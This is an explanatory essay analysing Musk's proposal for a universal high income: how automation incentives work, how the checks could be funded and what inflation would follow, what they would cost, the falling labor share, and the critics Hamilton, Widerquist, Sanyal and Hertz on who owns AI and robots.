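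An industry might have ten firms like the one in the example. If none of the workers they lay off finds another job, and workers spend half their pay on what the ten firms sell, each lost job removes $25,000 a year from the industry's sales. A firm that automates alone saves $2 million and loses $250,000 in sales. If all ten automate, each saves $2 million but loses $2.5 million in sales, leaving it $500,000 worse off. A firm that held back while the other nine automated would do even worse, losing $2.25 million in sales and saving nothing. Every firm therefore automates, even if its managers can foresee the result.

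Universal checks would not change this, because they would add the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not it automated. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem, and it should equal the loss that each firm imposes on the others. In this example, the tax would be $22,500 per job, enough to stop all ten firms from automating.

Hamilton understood Musk's plan as paying only people who lose their jobs, which would have a different effect. If the payments replaced 60 percent of lost pay with money from outside the industry, the sales lost for each job would fall from $25,000 to $10,000. Each firm would then gain $1 million when all ten automated. The payments would make automation slightly more attractive to each firm, as Hamilton fears, but also much less damaging to the rest of the industry.

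These are results from a theoretical model, not estimates of AI's actual effect on the economy. In the basic version, the firms' owners spend none of their income in the industry, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas still find some excess automation when they relax this assumption. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, as a strong enough version of Hamilton's optimism about workers would imply, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider such moves unlikely in the near term, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

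### Whether payments make people accept automation

Hamilton and Casar both assume that automation faces resistance, which payments could weaken. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, wrote in March that AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. But AI could be unpopular without dividing left from right. By September, Common Dreams was describing a nationwide movement against building AI data centers.

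An experiment in *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) gives Hamilton some support. The prospect of financial incentives improved workers' perceptions of automation technology, while the prospect of more say over its use had no significant effect. But an incentive for workers differs from an income for people who no longer have a job.

Jacobs's 2026 survey measures how much money it would take for people to give up their work. It covered 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India, of whom 7,106 had jobs. It offered each worker a guaranteed income, with benefits preserved, in return for quitting. The offers rose from 60 to 120 percent of the person's salary in 10-point steps. A slight majority would quit for 80 percent and about three-quarters for full pay, while 20 percent refused even the highest offer. Refusals ranged from 16 percent in the UK to 29 percent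 in India, where the online sample was mostly urban and university-educated.

These answers suggest that a large enough payment would satisfy many people. But Jacobs asked about quitting voluntarily, and workers whose occupation has disappeared cannot go back to work as people who quit usually can. The offers also rose with each person's salary, whereas Musk's checks would presumably be the same for everyone. A payment of $50,000 would replace all the pay of the workers in the example above but only half the pay of someone earning $100,000, a smaller share than Jacobs's lowest offer. The checks might therefore appeal least to well-paid office workers. White-collar workers were also more worried about their jobs, with 40 percent thinking AI at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers.

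Jacobs also found that people who felt more threatened by AI would accept less money. For each one-standard-deviation increase in perceived threat, people demanded two to four percentage points less income, or $1,000 to $2,000 a year on a salary of $50,000. This fits Hamilton's suspicion that fear works to the companies' advantage, but the difference is small, and Jacobs warns that the survey cannot show whether the fear caused it.

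Other evidence points against Hamilton. Jacobs cites earlier research finding that welfare payments did not stop workers displaced by technology from drifting toward populist parties. This is possibly because a payment does not replace the other things people get from a job. Of the workers he could categorize, Jacobs classified about 74 percent as valuing work mainly for its purpose, companionship or status. Among these groups, political pessimism rose most steeply when people expected AI to harm jobs in their industry. Musk's checks might succeed where past welfare payments failed because they would be far larger, but no government has tried anything like them.

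A direct test would ask people to choose between futures with and without a guaranteed income. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues used a suitable method, a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people, in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. Respondents in such an experiment compare packages whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. If adding a high income to a package made people accept many more job losses, Hamilton's argument would be much stronger.

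### Musk's motive and the merit of the checks

Amazon sponsored the 2024 survey of workers, and Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works, supported his survey. Both companies stand to gain if people come to accept automation. That is a good reason to look closely at how the researchers phrased their questions and chose their samples, but not to reject their results. Musk's argument likewise deserves scrutiny if he would profit from the policy, but it can still be sound, and the policy would have the same effects whoever proposed it.

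Musk's financial interest matters most where people have to take his word. Outsiders can work out what a check of a given size would cost, but they cannot easily judge how much Tesla's robots will produce in ten years, and his promise that prices will not rise depends on that output. His record on Optimus is another reason for caution.

Self-interest can also lead a rich person to support redistribution that the public would want anyway. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports a "pragmatic argument" by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, that billionaires should back taxes on AI wealth. If Musk favored checks because he feared public anger, his motive would be selfish, but the checks would still help people who needed the money.

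Several people have defended payments for reasons that do not depend on Musk. Andrew Yang campaigned on monthly payments long before Musk's post. *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy* (Smith, 2026), a Bloomberg column, starts with a local experiment in California. Under Michael Tubbs, its mayor at the time, a troubled city gave more than 100 low-income residents cash for two years with no conditions. Cities in 35 states followed, until Republicans tried to ban the programs. Smith says the movement has been "on life support" since then, which may be why Omar welcomed Musk to it. However, these programs are precedents for giving poor people some extra money, not for replacing a whole country's wages.

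Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was running for Congress, shares much of the critics' complaint about who profits from AI but still wants the government to send people money. He told Semafor that AI companies are growing rich on the public's data, ideas and work, so the gains should go back to the public. He proposed direct payments that would begin automatically if the economy met certain conditions, funded by government stakes in the leading AI companies and a tax on AI use. He also wants to limit tax write-offs for AI investment that leads to less work. That would weaken the incentive to automate, which Musk's checks leave in place.

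Bourne doesn't mention Musk's shares, and his objections to the checks would apply even if Musk had nothing to gain from them. He considers mass unemployment speculative and expects people to move into other jobs as machines take over particular tasks, because it will still make economic sense to have humans do what they are relatively best at. He also thinks a basic income costs too much. He prefers something narrower, as many economists seem to. A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, which Slashdot's article describes, found that economists favored more targeted responses to the disruption from AI.

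## Karl Widerquist on who would pay

Karl Widerquist has argued for a basic income for decades, and he agrees with Musk that the government should pay a high one. But in a reply posted on April 20, 2026, a few days after Musk's call, he faulted Musk for not saying that the richest 1, 10 or 20 percent of Americans should accept higher taxes to pay for it. He also dismissed Musk's promise of no inflation as "wishful thinking".

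Widerquist considers a universal high income just a good basic income under a new name. He takes "basic" to mean a base beneath whatever else people earn, and wants it to be as high as the country can sustain. He disagrees with Musk about why people need it. He points out that unemployment is no higher than in the 1960s, despite enormous automation since. He thinks the damage has come through low wages, inequality and insecure work, and that the payment is therefore already overdue.

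He overstates this when he says that most Americans have shared little, if at all, in the growth of the past half century. *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* (Hoynes and Rothstein, 2019) cites estimates that between 1980 and 2014 pretax income grew by 121 percent for the top tenth of Americans, 42 percent for the next four tenths, and only 1 percent for the bottom half. If half the country could gain so little from 34 years of growth, more output from robots may not reach people who have lost their wages unless the government redistributes it.

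### When new money raises prices

Widerquist concedes that Musk could be right about prices. In a post quoted in *The Abundance Paradigm* (Brown, 2026), Musk accepts that issuing money in "a normal economy" just raises the price of the same goods. The two men disagree about whether a country can rely on growing output to prevent such price increases year after year.

Economists relate money to prices with a simple equation:

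M × V = P × Q

M is the amount of money, V is the average number of times people spend each dollar in a year, P is the average price and Q is the quantity of goods sold. Both sides equal total spending, so the equation is true by definition. To predict prices with it, one has to assume something about V. The table is based on the assumption that people spend each dollar once a year.

| | Money | Goods | Price | Goods that $10 buys |
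|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | $100 | 100 | $1.00 | 10 |
| **Output doubles, no new money** | $100 | 200 | $0.50 | 20 |
| **Output doubles, government issues $100** | $200 | 200 | $1.00 | 10 |
| **A year later, no growth, government issues another $100** | $300 | 200 | $1.50 | 6.7 |

Musk has in mind the year when output doubles, when the government can issue $100 and the price stays at $1. But people need an income every year. If output then stays at 200 goods and the government issues another $100, the price rises to $1.50. To prevent that, the economy would have to produce 300 goods, or the government would have to use taxes. If the government collects $100 in tax each year and pays it out, the amount of money stays at $200 and the price at $1.

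Widerquist wants taxes for the same reason. He expects people who gain from the payment to spend more, so at some point wealthier people will have to spend less. This fits a theory called functional finance. Its basic idea, Widerquist writes in *Functional Finance and Universal Basic Income*, is that anything physically possible is financially possible. A government that issues its own currency can always make the payments, but it needs taxes to keep total spending within what the economy can produce. In *Macroeconomic Observations on Paying for and Funding Universal Basic Income*, Sawyer (2024) also sees limits to paying for a basic income with new money or borrowing, and argues that economists should generally assess it as a tax-funded program.

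The United States produces about $32 trillion of goods and services a year, going by estimates in the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026). If people spent each dollar once a year and output grew by 2.5 percent, the government could create about $800 billion in new money without raising prices. That is about $3,000 for each of the country's 267 million adults. The government would actually have to create less, because banks also create money when they lend.

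Musk expects much faster growth. The Miami Herald reported that he has projected Optimus could multiply economic output by 10 to 100. A tenfold increase over 20 years would require growth of about 12 percent a year. On the same assumptions, that growth could fund roughly $15,000 per adult in the first year, and more as the economy expanded.

So Musk's claim about inflation follows from his forecast, at least for a payment of that size. The danger is that Congress would have to commit to the checks before anyone knew whether the forecast was right. If growth were 2.5 percent, about four-fifths of the payment would need another source of funds. Growth that slowed after the robots arrived would also leave a gap in funding.

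The checks could also make money circulate faster, since people with low incomes tend to spend what they receive. If people spent each dollar 1.2 times a year instead of once, the price in the example would be $1.20 even with $200 of money and 200 goods.

### Who pays when the government creates the money

People who hold cash, bank deposits or bonds that repay a fixed number of dollars bear the cost of newly created money, even though nobody receives a tax bill. In the example, if output had doubled and the government had issued nothing, $10 would have bought 20 goods. Because the government issued $100, $10 buys only 10, so these people miss out on falling prices. If the government keeps issuing money when output isn't growing, they lose outright, because their $10 soon buys fewer than 7 goods.

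Owners of robots lose nothing in this way. A robot that makes 50 goods still makes 50 goods, and its price in dollars tends to move with other prices. The same is broadly true of shares in the company that builds it. Most of Musk's wealth is in shares, so a money-financed payment would cost him very little. Forbes Türkiye estimated his wealth in October at $923 billion. A 1 percent tax on that wealth would cost him about $9 billion a year.

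Widerquist's criticism supports the self-interest charge on this point. Under a plan without taxes, people who own robots and shares would pay almost nothing, even though they would gain most from automation.

The public as a whole would not necessarily lose. Suppose ten people hold the original $100 between them, and each receives a $10 check when output doubles. Someone who held $2 could have bought 4 goods if prices had halved, but with the check has $12 and can buy 12. Someone who held $40 could have bought 80 goods, but now has $50 and can buy only 50. Anyone who held less than the average of $10 gains, and a robot owner with no cash gains the full $10. People with large savings in cash or bonds lose, including some retired people of modest means as well as rich investors.

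Even the savers' loss is smaller than it looks, because prices would probably not have halved without the checks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, aims for 2 percent annual inflation. If robots pushed prices down, it would try to get more money into circulation anyway, mainly by making borrowing cheaper. Compared with that policy, the checks would mostly change who receives the new money. Brown, who supports Musk's idea, wants the money to go evenly to the whole population instead of to a few wealthy people who profit from lending.

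Other ways of funding the same check would put the cost on different people:

| Source of funds | Who bears most of the cost | What owners of shares and robots pay |
|---|---|---|
| **New money, matched by growth** | Holders of cash and fixed-value debt, who miss out on falling prices | Nothing on those assets |
| **New money, without growth** | Holders of cash and fixed-value debt, through rising prices | Nothing on those assets |
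| **Borrowing** | Later taxpayers, who pay the interest | Depends on later taxes |
| **Sales tax** | Everyone, in proportion to spending | Little compared with their wealth |
| **Taxes on high incomes, profits or wealth** | Rich households and shareholders | Most of the cost |

The government could also use income from shares that it owned itself.

### What $12,000 a year would cost

Musk has not named an amount, so any estimate of the cost has to assume one. A common choice is $12,000 a year for every adult, or the $1,000 a month that Andrew Yang promised. In 2019 Hoynes and Rothstein estimated that this would cost roughly $3 trillion a year, about 75 percent of federal spending in 2017. They concluded that it would require "nearly doubling federal tax revenue" unless Congress cut other programs. The Washington Post repeated this claim in 2026, in the article that Slashdot excerpted.

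The claim was about right for 2017, when the government collected roughly $3.3 trillion, but it is now out of date. With 267 million adults, the payment would cost $3.2 trillion. Federal revenue reached a record $5.40 trillion in the year to September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026), so taxes would have to rise by 59 percent. For fiscal 2025, when revenue was $5.2 trillion according to the CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025), the increase would have been 62 percent.

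But $12,000 also buys less than it used to. In 2017 it nearly reached the official poverty line for an adult living alone, which was $12,752. By 2024 the line had risen to $15,940. A payment of $16,000 would cost $4.3 trillion, or 79 percent of current revenue. Adding $8,000 for each child would bring the total to $4.86 trillion, or 90 percent. So "nearly doubling" still fairly describes what it would take to pay everyone a poverty-line income.

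The government also runs a deficit of $1.99 trillion. To close it and pay each adult $12,000, the government would have to raise 96 percent more revenue.

Congress could reduce the cost by paying fewer people or cutting other programs. Hoynes and Rothstein estimated that leaving out people over 65 would save about a fifth. They wrote that eliminating every existing transfer program, about half of federal spending, "would make only a dent in the cost". This understates the savings, since half of 2017 spending was about $2 trillion, or two-thirds of their $3 trillion cost estimate. Their better argument is that Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid serve retired, disabled and sick people, whose needs a uniform check would not meet. A basic income that replaced existing programs would give the poorest families much less help than they get now.

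A comfortable income would cost much more. Paying every adult $50,000 a year would cost $13.4 trillion, about two and a half times what the government now collects and 41 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. If the economy grew tenfold, as Musk predicts, and the number of adults stayed the same, the same payment would cost about 4 percent of GDP.

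### Gross and net cost

These are all gross costs, which count every check and ignore what recipients pay back in tax. Widerquist uses the net cost, which subtracts those taxes. In his reply to Musk, he cites his study with Jack Rossbach of Georgetown University in Qatar. They found that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty would cost 2.67 percent of GDP.

Their calculation uses payments of $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child, and a new 50 percent tax on other income up to the point where the tax cancels out the payment. An adult living alone on earnings of $20,000 would receive $16,000 and pay $10,000 in new tax, for a net gain of $6,000. At earnings of $32,000 or more, the new tax would be $16,000, so the person would gain nothing. About 130 million people would come out ahead, and their gains add up to a net cost of $784 billion, about a sixth of the gross cost.

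The net and gross figures can both be right. The government would have to collect the full $4.86 trillion, so its tax revenue would nearly double, but most of the money would return to the people who paid it. The net figure better measures how much the rich would have to give up.

The gross figure reflects how many people would face higher tax rates. Someone earning $30,000 would gain just $1,000 from the plan but would lose half of any raise to the new tax, on top of existing taxes. A couple with two children earning slightly less than the break-even income would face a combined rate of almost 70 percent. Congress could lower these rates, but that would raise the net cost. The estimate assumes that nobody would work less because of the plan.

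Widerquist adds that the country could have "a pretty high UBI" for 9 percent of GDP, roughly the share that a poverty-line payment would have cost half a century ago. The study puts the net cost of paying $24,000 per adult and $12,000 per child at 6.59 percent of GDP, so 9 percent would fund somewhat larger payments. Many people could live on such an income, but it would not pay for the luxuries Musk has promised.

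The government would need the $784 billion every year. Musk's whole fortune, if the government could sell it for $923 billion, would last about 14 months, which is one reason to look beyond the richest few for the money. An ordinary income tax would also miss much of his wealth, because the United States taxes gains on shares only when the owner sells them. The study lists several taxes that would reach wealthy people, including taxes on land, capital gains and wealth, but Widerquist's reply does not propose a particular one.

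The low net cost depends on most people having other income to tax, as they did in 2024. If AI eliminated most jobs, as Musk has often predicted, far fewer people could pay back their checks in taxes, and the net cost would rise toward the gross cost, 15 percent of today's GDP. Most of the money would then have to come from people who still had large incomes, chiefly those who owned the machines.

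Jesse Rothstein, a former chief economist at the US Department of Labor, made this point to the Washington Post, saying that the only way to fund a basic income was to "massively tax those enormously rich people who own the UBI machines". He called it "a nice surprise" to hear Musk advocating that, but Musk's April post had advocated only the checks, not the tax. The tax would matter more if AI took jobs as Musk forecasts, because people other than the owners would have less to contribute.

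### The objections of Reason and Sanjeev Sanyal

Other critics think the plan addresses a problem, mass unemployment, that will not arise. *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, accepts Musk's claim that AI will push prices down but predicts no mass unemployment. Machines have been taking over tasks for about 300 years, and the number of jobs has kept growing. The article argues that even if AI becomes better than people at everything, people will still have a comparative advantage in some work, if only because people like dealing with other people.

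Its main example is translation, which AI has long done fairly well. In 2023 the journalist Timothy Lee found that translation had become cheaper and customers were buying more of it. Some translators had specialized in legal or medical texts, some used AI to work faster, and others had left the industry.

This evidence is three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Comparative advantage also means only that people can find something useful to do, not that the work will pay enough to live on. If a robot can do a job for $3 an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person more. Widerquist and Reason agree that automation has not caused lasting mass unemployment. Reason concludes that people don't need the payments. Widerquist thinks they do because so many jobs pay badly, so disproving Musk's forecast would not refute his argument.

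Like Hamilton, Reason expects payments to discourage people from looking for new work, which would create the joblessness that Musk wants to relieve. People working less could also cause inflation. If output in the earlier example fell from 200 goods to 180 because people stopped working, the price would rise to $1.11 even without any new money.

The article is wrong to say a universal income pays people "not to work", since they would keep it if they took a job. But people with a guaranteed income need wages less, and the taxes that fund it reduce what they gain from working. In *Do Mainstream or MMT Economics give good reason to question the sustainability*, Widerquist accepts that nobody can tell from theory alone whether enough people would keep working. He thinks the only way to be certain how high a payment the country can sustain is to try.

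Sanyal, the former adviser to India's finance minister, explained his objection more fully in posts quoted by Business Today (2026). He accuses Musk of assuming that the world has a fixed number of jobs and that consumers want only a fixed amount. By that logic, he says, there should be no jobs or inflation today, because people already have more than the richest person could have imagined in 1800. Asked which jobs AI would create, he replied that nobody could forecast them, just as nobody in the late 19th century could guess the impact of electricity. He would rather have flexible labor markets and let failed businesses close than rely on a grand plan.

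History supports Sanyal on the growth of consumer demand, but this is a weak reply to Musk on inflation. Wanting more does not raise the general price level unless people also have more money or spend it faster. Prices have risen since 1800 largely because the money supply grew faster than output. Musk predicts that output will now grow faster than the money supply, and Sanyal's comparison does not show otherwise.

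Sanyal gave no figures for his warning that a universal high income would "bankrupt any government that attempts it". He has a strong case if the government borrows the money. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimates that the federal deficit was 6.2 percent of GDP in fiscal 2026 and that debt held by the public had reached 100 percent. Borrowing another $3.2 trillion a year for payments of $12,000 would raise the deficit to about 16 percent. If the deficit stayed at that level and GDP grew by 5 percent a year in dollar terms, the debt would reach roughly 190 percent of GDP within ten years. The Congressional Budget Office projects 120 percent for 2036 without the payments.

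A government that borrows in its own currency can create money to repay its debts, so high inflation would be more likely than bankruptcy. Congress could avoid both by raising taxes. A permanent universal income would require what the Miami Herald called "sustained deficit spending at scale" only if Congress did not raise taxes enough to pay for it.

Sanyal's optimism about jobs also weakens his warning about public finances. If AI creates as much work as he expects, most people will have wages to tax, and a modest basic income will have a fairly low net cost. Payments would be hardest to fund if he is wrong and wages largely disappear.

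## Noreena Hertz on who would own the machines

A tax on the owners of AI and robots would help pay for Musk's checks, but they would still own the machines. Noreena Hertz, an honorary professor at University College London's Policy Lab, sees this as a central flaw in a universal high income. In an essay for Project Syndicate (2026), she calls the plans of Musk and other technology leaders "socialism from above", in which "they keep the means of production, we get allowances".

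Hertz wrote her essay before Musk's April 2026 post calling for federal checks. The essay, which the Ethiopian newspaper Addis Fortune printed on January 3, 2026, begins with remarks he made at a Saudi-US investment forum in November 2025. Her criticism still applies to the post, which did not mention ownership.

She also had other AI leaders in mind, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose proposed American Equity Fund would tax large companies and land to pay every adult a dividend. She credits them with being unusually candid in accepting that if machines do the work more cheaply, workers will receive a smaller share of national income and will need another source of income.

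### Her three doubts

Hertz first doubts that the money will come. AI leaders promise dividends once the productivity gains have arrived. By then, she expects much of the value to have turned into concentrated shareholdings and inherited fortunes, and she says people with such fortunes "rarely volunteer to dilute themselves". She compares hoping they will to asking Victorian mill owners to invent the welfare state. Musk's record so far mostly supports her, since the SpaceX shares he has pledged to American children come to little more than 1 percent of his wealth. But Congress can tax large fortunes without their owners' consent, so her point is strong only if great wealth also lets the owners block the tax.

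She then asks about countries that have no leading AI company. If AI eliminates jobs there while the profits go to California, Seattle or Shenzhen, their governments will have displaced workers to support and few AI owners to tax. Musk's checks would come from the US Treasury and would not help these workers, although he has promised better medical care to everyone in the world.

Hertz suggests an International AI Dividend Fund that would pay the countries that automation hits hardest. A modest levy on the profits or computing use of the largest AI and cloud companies would finance it. She admits the fund would be imperfect and politically difficult.

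It would probably also be small. US corporate profits have reached a record 14.9 percent of gross domestic product, or about $4.9 trillion a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026). A 10 percent levy on all these profits, a much wider base than Hertz proposes, would raise $490 billion, or about $62 a year for each of the nearly 8 billion people outside the United States. If the fund paid only the billion people worst affected, each would get $490 a year, which would help a great deal in the poorest countries but would not replace a wage in most others.

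It also matters whether a levy applies to AI profits or to computing use. SpaceX's AI segment made a loss in 2025, so a levy on profits would have collected nothing from it. A levy on computing would have collected something, but would also make useful computing more expensive.

Hertz's remaining doubt is about meaning. She thinks people need to contribute and to feel needed, so she would spend a significant part of the gains from AI on care, education, the arts and local democracy. Jacobs's survey suggests that many people would feel the loss. But they would feel it whoever owned the robots, so this is a reason to do more than send checks.

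### Richer with a smaller share

Hertz expects some people to reply that ownership does not matter if the income is high enough. To test that reply, suppose national income is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. Automation then raises national income to 300, while workers' pay falls to 30. The table shows the results of different payments from the owners to the public, ignoring inflation and assuming that the public owns no shares.

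| | National income | Public | Owners | Public's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before automation** | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| **After, no payment** | 300 | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| **After, payment of 60** | 300 | 90 | 210 | 30% |
| **After, payment of 150** | 300 | 180 | 120 | 60% |

With a payment of 60, the public has 50 percent more than before, although its share of national income has halved. The owners have more than five times as much as before and receive 170 of the 200 in new income. Critics and supporters can therefore both be right, since owners would capture most of the gain and the public would still be better off. Keeping the public's share at 60 percent would require a payment of 150, or 56 percent of the owners' income instead of 22 percent.

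Whether people should mind the smaller share depends partly on what they want to buy. Robots could make so much food and clothing that the public's 90 would buy much more of them than its 60 did. But people would still compete with the owners for a fixed supply of good land, and the public's share of the money available to bid for it would have fallen from 60 to 30 percent. The number of seats in Congress is also fixed, and money helps to win them.

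The public also earns less of its income. Before automation, it earned all 60. Afterwards, two-thirds of its 90 comes from a payment that the government could reduce. If the payment fell below 30, people would be worse off than before automation, in an economy three times as large. The example also assumes that the government taxes the owners to fund the payment. If the government created the money instead, the owners would bear much less of the cost.

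### How far the labor share has fallen

American workers' share of income was already falling before useful humanoid robots existed. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8 percent, the lowest in records going back to 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* put it at 53.7 percent a quarter earlier and 63.9 percent at the start of 2000.

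Another official measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter. This is lower than the Bureau's figure partly because it leaves out the self-employed, whose earnings the Bureau counts partly as pay. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half of the country's income.

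As International Business Times pointed out, a falling share does not always mean lower earnings. If the labor share falls from 63.9 to 52.8 percent, workers' total pay still rises as long as output grows by more than 21 percent, and the US economy has grown by far more than that since 2000. Workers' total pay has risen while their share has fallen, as in the example, though without a special payment. But in the latest figures, Shopifreaks reported, pay rose by 2.6 percent, which was flat or slightly negative after inflation.

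It is hard to say how much of this fall AI has caused. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that labor's share of income began to fall in 2001, fell faster after the pandemic and dropped particularly steeply over the past year. In EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Barr lists three explanations from the research: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. Changes in how statisticians divide income between labor and capital explain some, but not all, of the fall.

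In Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York concluded that the decline since the pandemic followed patterns similar to those in earlier recessions and recoveries. Workers' share fell within industries, and business did not shift to any important degree toward industries that rely more on machines.

That result does not rule out AI, because software that replaced a few people at every bank and retailer would also reduce the labor share within industries. The New York Fed's chart of the labor share stops in 2025, so it does not show the latest drop. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, does see a connection. He said that AI had raised productivity and allowed many firms to delay or reduce hiring (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about recent quarters, but AI cannot explain a decline that was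 well under way by 2010.

The labor share has also fallen much less so far than in the example, where it drops from 60 to 10 percent. At the average pace of decline since 2000, it would take about a century to reach 10 percent. At the pace of the second quarter of 2026, it would take about 12 years, though a single quarter is a poor basis for a projection.

### Why ownership might keep concentrating

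Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that full automation could produce a much sharper break. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

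In the past, machines needed workers, so the return on each new piece of equipment fell as owners bought more. A workshop with ten carpenters, for example, gains little from its thirtieth hammer. Workers became more valuable because they had more equipment to use, and their wages rose. This kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20 and 40 percent. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labor in the United States.

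A robot that can do everything a worker does needs no worker to operate it. Owners could then keep adding robots without running short of people, and nearly all income would eventually go to whoever owned them. The starting distribution of ownership would therefore matter a great deal. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, while the poorer half own 1 percent and the next 40 percent own 6 percent. (The Federal Reserve's newer survey puts that last group's holdings at 17 percent, still well below its share of households.) Ordinary savers also have little access to the many AI companies that are not publicly traded.

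Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 10 percent a year. One reinvests all its returns and the other spends half. After 50 years the first family is about ten times as rich as the second. A family with no fortune could not catch up by working, because it would earn little from its labor compared with what owners earn from robots.

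Trammell and Patel conclude that limiting inequality would require a steeply progressive tax on capital, ideally worldwide. One country acting alone would struggle, because investors could build their next robots elsewhere. An investor with equal holdings in two countries could put all new investment into the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the holdings there would be twice those in the other country after about a decade. If capital earns 100 percent, this would take less than a year. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth.

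This supports Hertz in two ways. Poor countries have caught up with rich ones mainly by putting their workers to better use, and Trammell and Patel expect this catching up to slow or stop once robots can replace those workers. They also want to redistribute capital itself, since taxing only the income from it would leave control of the machines with a few people. But their argument depends on automation going much further than it has. They write that workers' share of income could even rise if important work still needed people.

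### Thompson's reply

Ben Thompson answered within days in *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology newsletter, Stratechery. He asks whether it matters who owns the robots "if every material desire is already met". He reasons that if AI can do every job, it can do them all for everyone.

In the discussion under Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* (2026), a reader replied that "can" and "will" are different. In the example, the economy produces 300 with or without a government payment, but the public gets 30 without one.

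Thompson's argument is stronger if output grows as much as Musk predicts. Suppose national income rose from 100 to 100,000 and the public received only 1 percent of it. That 1,000 would be nearly 17 times the 60 that workers earned before automation. Owners could keep 99 percent of income and still provide everyone with material comfort, so modest generosity might be enough. If income only tripled, as in the earlier example, people would need a much larger share, and somebody would have to make the owners give it up.

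Thompson also doubts that such capable AI would stay under human control or leave property law unchanged. If he is right, today's shareholdings would be a poor guide to who ends up in charge. That would not resolve Hertz's concern, because the public might not control the machines either.

His other objection is that people will keep finding work for one another. Farming employed 81 percent of Americans in 1810 and about 1 percent now, and new jobs replaced the old ones. Thompson thinks people will still want podcasts, art and companionship from other people even if machines can supply them. If they spent 40 percent of their income on such things, labor would still receive a large share of national income however good the robots became. Trammell and Patel expect most buyers to accept the machine-made version. The two sides disagree about what people will buy when machine-made goods are very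 cheap. The decline in farm employment provides little evidence about that, because the people who left farming moved into work that machines could not do.

Thompson suspects that worries about inequality in a world of plenty are really envy. Some of them may be, but Hertz, like Trammell and Patel, is also worried about power. Abundant goods would not distribute power more evenly.

### The power to withhold work

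Hertz writes that the payment would be "enough to live on but not enough to challenge those in power". She does not explain why people who live on a payment would be weaker than people who live on wages. Trammell and Patel describe an argument that does, citing the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson and the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel. The argument is that industrialization helped democracy spread because it gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organize. If AI takes that economic power away, workers may lose political power too.

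Workers have this power because they can stop working. Before automation, the machines in the example need people to run them, so a general strike could stop nearly all of the 100 in output. After automation, a strike might stop only the 30 or so that still depends on workers. People living entirely on the payment have no job to strike from. If Congress cut the payment, the owners would save money, and the recipients could vote and protest but could not reduce the owners' output.

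Justin Haskins and Richard Heart raised a similar worry in April, warning that the government could use the checks to control people. Hertz is worried about owners rather than officials, but in both cases people would depend on a decision they could not easily influence. Public ownership of the robots would weaken the owners but would not solve the problem Haskins and Heart described, since officials would then control both the machines and the payments.

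While employers still need people, however, a guaranteed income would give workers more leverage, because they could afford to strike for longer or turn down a bad job. The checks would weaken the public only if they came with, or helped create, an economy in which few employers needed anyone. If Barr's explanations for the labor share are right, workers' leverage has also been declining for some time without any checks.

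Votes are another source of power. Retired Americans cannot go on strike, yet politicians rarely dare to cut Social Security, because retired people vote in large numbers and younger workers expect to retire one day. Musk's checks would go to everyone, so even more people might defend them. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation, though they do not assume it will. One reason they give is that people no longer needed for production may still be able to cause enough destruction to demand a say. They also warn that a government with a robotic army could put down a revolt without popular support.

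Hertz says that a stipend "can pacify" but can also be "tinder for revolt". If revolt remains possible, owners have a selfish reason to keep paying. Bélisle-Pipon (2025) suggests that AI leaders already think this way, and describes their support for a basic income as a strategic move to prevent a backlash. This interpretation of their interests is not evidence of what Musk intended.

### Whether elites share power without a threat

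Hertz's comparison with the mill owners assumes that people at the top give up money or power only when forced to. Several famous reforms fit this view. Britain's Parliament extended the vote to more of the middle class in 1832, after riots in Bristol and other cities. Otto von Bismarck, Germany's conservative chancellor, introduced national health insurance in 1883, five years after banning socialist organizations. He hoped it would draw workers away from socialism. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits.

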